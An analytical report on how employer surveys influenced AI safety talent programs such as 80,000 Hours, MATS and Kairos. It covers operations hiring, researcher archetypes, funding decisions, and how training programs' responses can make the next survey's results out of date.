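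Many employers probably did need operations staff in 2018 and were not just repeating an article about a movement-wide shortage. Leaders already know their own vacancies, so such an article should mainly change what they say about the movement. But mentions of operations rose by ten for leaders' own organisations and by eight for the movement. Relabelling administrators as operations staff explains little of this, because the number of leaders who wanted administrators for their own organisations fell only from ten to eight.

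The 2018 results did not give 80,000 Hours independent support for the campaign, because much the same group had answered the previous year's survey, on which 80,000 Hours had based its article. It described the 2018 results as consistent with that article.

The campaign reached job seekers. By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours had made operations one of its recommended career paths and noticed many more people discussing such work. 80,000 Hours also helped fill specific posts. It encouraged Habiba Islam, a barrister turned consultant, to apply for a senior administrative job shared by two Oxford research institutes, and it found the head of research operations for one of them.

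Interest in operations careers later faded, and the shortage eased for a while. 80,000 Hours added a note to the article saying that several hiring rounds had succeeded and that vacancies had become more competitive, partly because of its own efforts. *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations* (Nathan, January 2021) observed that people were discussing operations careers less and had written little about them for a couple of years. Then funding grew in 2021 and 2022, and 80,000 Hours told readers that organisations needed more operations staff again.

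### From the 2025 answers to career advice

80,000 Hours used the 2025 survey more directly, asking employers how applicants should prepare and passing the answers on to readers. It added links to its events board and a recommendation to meet employers at conferences.

The 80,000 Hours profile *Scaling organisations making AI go well* is also explicitly based on surveys, and it recommends operations work to a narrower group of people than the 2018 campaign did. 80,000 Hours told readers in 2018 that someone smart and hardworking could usually learn operations fairly quickly. The newer profile reports that employers struggled most to fill senior posts, such as chief operating officer, director of operations and senior programme manager.

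The two pieces of recent advice are also hard to reconcile. In its newsletter, 80,000 Hours told applicants to show employers their abilities by working in public. But in its profile, it acknowledges that managers, unlike researchers, can't easily point to work that demonstrates their judgement. A project manager might do better to run a small event for an organisation than to publish essays about management.

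### What MATS decided in 2024

After its 2024 interviews, MATS announced three decisions about whom to select and how to train them. Yams and colleagues described them as follows:

- **Favour Iterators.** MATS found them comparatively easy to identify, train and place in jobs, and expected experienced ones to be able to fill many jobs suited to Connectors.
- **Avoid selecting strongly against Amplifiers.** Existing efforts to recruit or train them were not meeting demand, and new organisations would need them.
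- **Give Connectors a residency instead of a bootcamp.** They needed regular contact with experts, and judging them on short-term results could hold back their development.

The report also discussed offering fewer optional seminars. MATS had already committed to that because attendance fell as participants concentrated on research, so the change can't be attributed to the interviews.

MATS could favour Iterators when screening applications, but mentors ranked the remaining candidates. Employers' survey answers did not determine who the mentors were. Ryan Kidd told Haimes that MATS had studied how Open Philanthropy made funding decisions and set up a committee of the experts Open Philanthropy would have consulted. He said MATS had used this committee for years without asking the funder to approve its choices.

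Later cohorts give some indirect evidence that the interviews had an influence. Fellows' technical ability rose, and many mentors were more interested in experiments than in strategy, both of which fit a preference for Iterators. But a program with more applicants can choose stronger ones whatever its policy, so the influence is plausible but unproven. Counting the three types among fellows admitted before and after 2024 would be a better test.

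There is more evidence on Amplifiers. About 18 months after the report, Kidd called them the "low-hanging fruit" of field-building and said the idea came from the interviews. In 2026 MATS decided to launch a track for founders and field-builders, which goes well beyond not rejecting Amplifiers. Kairos counts the track among the changes that followed its April argument about generalists, but Kidd had already posted *AI safety undervalues founders* in November 2025, according to the EA Forum index *Building the field of AI safety*. The 2024 interviews, Kairos's argument and Kidd's experience advising an incubator could all have contributed to the decision.

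MATS also applied the new category to its own staff, describing its research managers as amplifiers in a post recruiting more of them in Berkeley and London. Fellows estimated that these managers helped them get 18% more done. A manager with six fellows would therefore add about as much work as one extra fellow (6 × 0.18 = 1.08). Daniel Filan, the senior research manager who made this comparison, thought the estimates were plausibly but not obviously accurate. MATS employed research managers before it published the interviews, so the interviews did not lead it to create the role.

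The claim that MATS created a residency for Connectors because of the interviews is unsupported. Some participants were already staying for an extra research phase in spring 2024, so a longer stay alone would not show that MATS had acted on its decision. It would be more convincing to find that MATS had changed how it judged Connectors or given them more access to experts.

MATS's findings also influenced at least one person outside the program. The reader who had compared asking for Connectors to asking for chief executives still said the report had made them give more weight to finding Iterators. This reader seems to have been thinking about programs for teenagers, and MATS cautioned them that teenagers would enter a job market with different needs.

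### What employers asked of fellowships in 2025

In the 2025 interviews, employers told MATS how training programs could help them:

- **Evaluate people for longer.** Some employers found three months too short to judge a researcher's independence.
- **Run four-week trials.** Some organisations wanted to see many more people briefly, accepting that little research would get done.
- **Standardise mentors' assessments.** Each fellow would leave with a review of their research taste, speed, communication and independence.
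- **Provide experience with production code.** Fellows would share computing clusters, work in a large codebase and submit changes for others to review.
- **Place people in real policy work.** Fellows would join congressional offices, think tanks or government agencies, instead of doing policy projects on their own.
- **Teach strategy more broadly.** Researchers would learn about forecasting, the economics of computing power and the assumptions behind different research agendas.

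Programs could meet the requests for both longer evaluations and shorter trials by running the two in sequence. For example, a program might give 60 people a four-week trial and invite the best 15 to stay for six months. The interviewees estimated that short trials would let them screen four to five times as many people. Cutting a twelve-week placement to four weeks only triples the number of people who can use each place in a year, so the interviewees presumably assumed that each trial would also take less of a mentor's time.

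The closest thing to standard assessments is Talent Commons, a database that Kairos was testing with several American field-building organisations in September 2026. With candidates' consent, programs share information about participants and job applicants, and employers can search the database for people to hire. This could help a capable fellow whose mentor the employer doesn't know. However, Kairos promises candidates that they can see everything on their profiles, so if mentors' assessments go into the database, mentors may become as reluctant to criticise as the professors whose references employers already ignore.

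Kairos also plans to hire research managers for SPAR, its part-time research program, to support inexperienced mentors. That would ease the shortage of supervision that the interviewees described. Both projects match what employers told MATS in late 2025, so the interviews may plausibly have influenced Kairos. However, Kairos had noticed the same problems in its own programs and does not credit the interviews.

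It is unclear how far other fellowships have taken up the requests. Some would be much harder to meet than others. A program can write an assessment form in an afternoon, but it needs an AI company's permission to give fellows access to production code and a congressional office's agreement to place fellows there.

### Why Kairos received $50 million

Kairos announced in September 2026 that Coefficient Giving had given it $50 million for two years, one of the funder's largest commitments to AI safety field-building. Kairos had three employees in January and 12 when it announced the grant, and it planned to have 18 by the end of the year.

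Kairos changed its strategy in February, citing new beliefs about talent bottlenecks, more confidence in its ability to run ambitious projects, and more available funding. Its April argument about generalists drew on conversations with senior leaders. What employers said therefore had a stated influence on its plans, though Kairos changed its strategy before it published the argument.

Kairos's announcement of the grant cites no employer survey, but it thanks the funder, Coefficient Giving, for "substantially shaping the strategy underlying our new plans". The two organizations had worked together before the argument about generalists appeared. In July 2025 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, handed Kairos its funding program for AI safety university groups.

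Kairos will spend the $50 million grant not only on generalists but also on expanding SPAR, supporting student groups and running workshops, including some on biosecurity. Kairos based part of its reasoning on its own figures. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos had identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at AI safety organisations after its programs.

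The Generator Residency is the part most closely connected to employers' answers. Kairos started it with Constellation because Kairos thought generalists were a growing bottleneck. *Head of Talent Operations*, a Kairos job advertisement, describes the residency as a place for generalists to propose and carry out projects, with advisers from organisations including OpenAI. This suits future founders and program managers. It may be less useful to an employer who needs a director of operations next month, since running one's own project is different from keeping someone else's organisation running.

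Coefficient Giving's public appeals for founders and grantmakers drew on its own experience of applications and vacancies, so they are evidence from only one organisation.

At least one grantmaker has sought broader evidence from employers by running one of the two surveys behind 80,000 Hours' profile on scaling organisations. This does not link the employers' answers to any particular grant.

### How programs change the next survey's answers

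When training programs respond to a survey, they make its results out of date. Suppose AI safety organisations have 20 operations vacancies and only ten good candidates. A survey reports the shortage, and three programs each train ten more people without consulting one another. Employers have hired the original ten candidates by the time the training ends, so 30 newly trained people compete for the ten remaining jobs. The next survey finds no shortage, and the programs close. If new funding creates another 30 vacancies a year later, employers are short of people again.

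The history of operations looks somewhat like this, though changes in funding probably mattered at least as much as the campaign. The same may be happening with research. In 2024 MATS decided to favour Iterators because employers wanted them. By late 2025 employers still wanted them, but reported more promising juniors than they could supervise. MATS suggested that training people to set new research agendas might be more valuable than training them to work on existing ones. Many other programs had also grown by then, so MATS can have caused only a small part of the change.

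Programs can also make a shortage worse. Clay argued that research fellowships do this by drawing people away from other jobs, and wanted field-wide coordination and an independent study of how the field distributes its talent.

MATS reported that funders preferred established research directions in 2024, and gave as examples Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals and the agendas of MATS's own mentors. But Open Philanthropy funded MATS, and the committee that chose the mentors was meant to reproduce Open Philanthropy's judgement. The funders' answers were useful to anyone seeking a grant, but they partly described demand that the funders and MATS had created.

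Some graduates go on to answer the surveys as employers. MATS alumni have founded organisations and will have vacancies to fill. They may know especially well what a fellowship teaches, but they are likely to look for people like themselves. MATS could check for this by reporting alumni's answers separately from other employers'.

### The risks of following surveys and of ignoring them

In early 2018, 80,000 Hours spoke to several leading AI safety researchers. Some of them thought newcomers should be able to get into one of the world's top three or so doctoral programs in machine learning, a higher standard than 80,000 Hours had used when advising people the year before. 80,000 Hours raised its standard to being able to get into a top ten program, but it was too unsure of the new advice to tell people already following the old advice to change course.

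Most of those people were doing graduate study in machine learning, which also prepared them for AI policy, engineering or well-paid work elsewhere. Outdated advice does less damage when the training it recommended has other uses. A year spent learning general management is still useful if AI safety organisations stop hiring managers, but one laboratory's research methods may have few uses elsewhere.

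Training people without evidence of demand can leave them without jobs. Kidd remembered 2022 as a year when money was plentiful, people launched many field-building projects and "everyone" moved to the San Francisco Bay Area for the summer. Very few of them got jobs, and Kidd thought they had come about two years too early. MATS was one of the few projects from that time to survive. Asking a dozen employers how many people they expected to hire that year might have discouraged people from starting some of the others.

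Old evidence is therefore usually better than none. Suppose one of four roles is short of people. A program that picks a role at random will be right 25% of the time, while one that follows a year-old survey might be right 60% of the time. But if ten programs follow the same survey and it is wrong, they will all train people for the wrong job. This is why the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund's warning about deferring to the 2024 survey matters. A program director in Brussels could check whether a survey's results apply locally by asking five nearby employers about their next vacancy.

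Programs are also more likely to fill a shortage before it disappears if their participants start doing valuable work quickly. Kairos once thought that its most promising participants would take one to three years to do so, but now estimates five to nine months. The new estimate covers only roughly the top 10% of participants in SPAR and the top 30% in its program for student organisers, so others may take much longer.

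The hiring managers who spoke to BlueDot mainly wanted people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about the risks of AI. These qualities are hard to teach, and a short course can't give people years of experience, so a training program may do more good by finding experienced people and introducing them to the field than by adding lessons.

MATS never meant its 2024 advice to last. In the comments under that report, yams and colleagues compared the right approach to repeatedly "tasting the soup" and adding whatever it needs. This is practical for a ten-week program that admits new people several times a year. But a student chooses a doctorate only once, and should give more weight to needs that have come up in several surveys than to whatever ranked first in the latest one.
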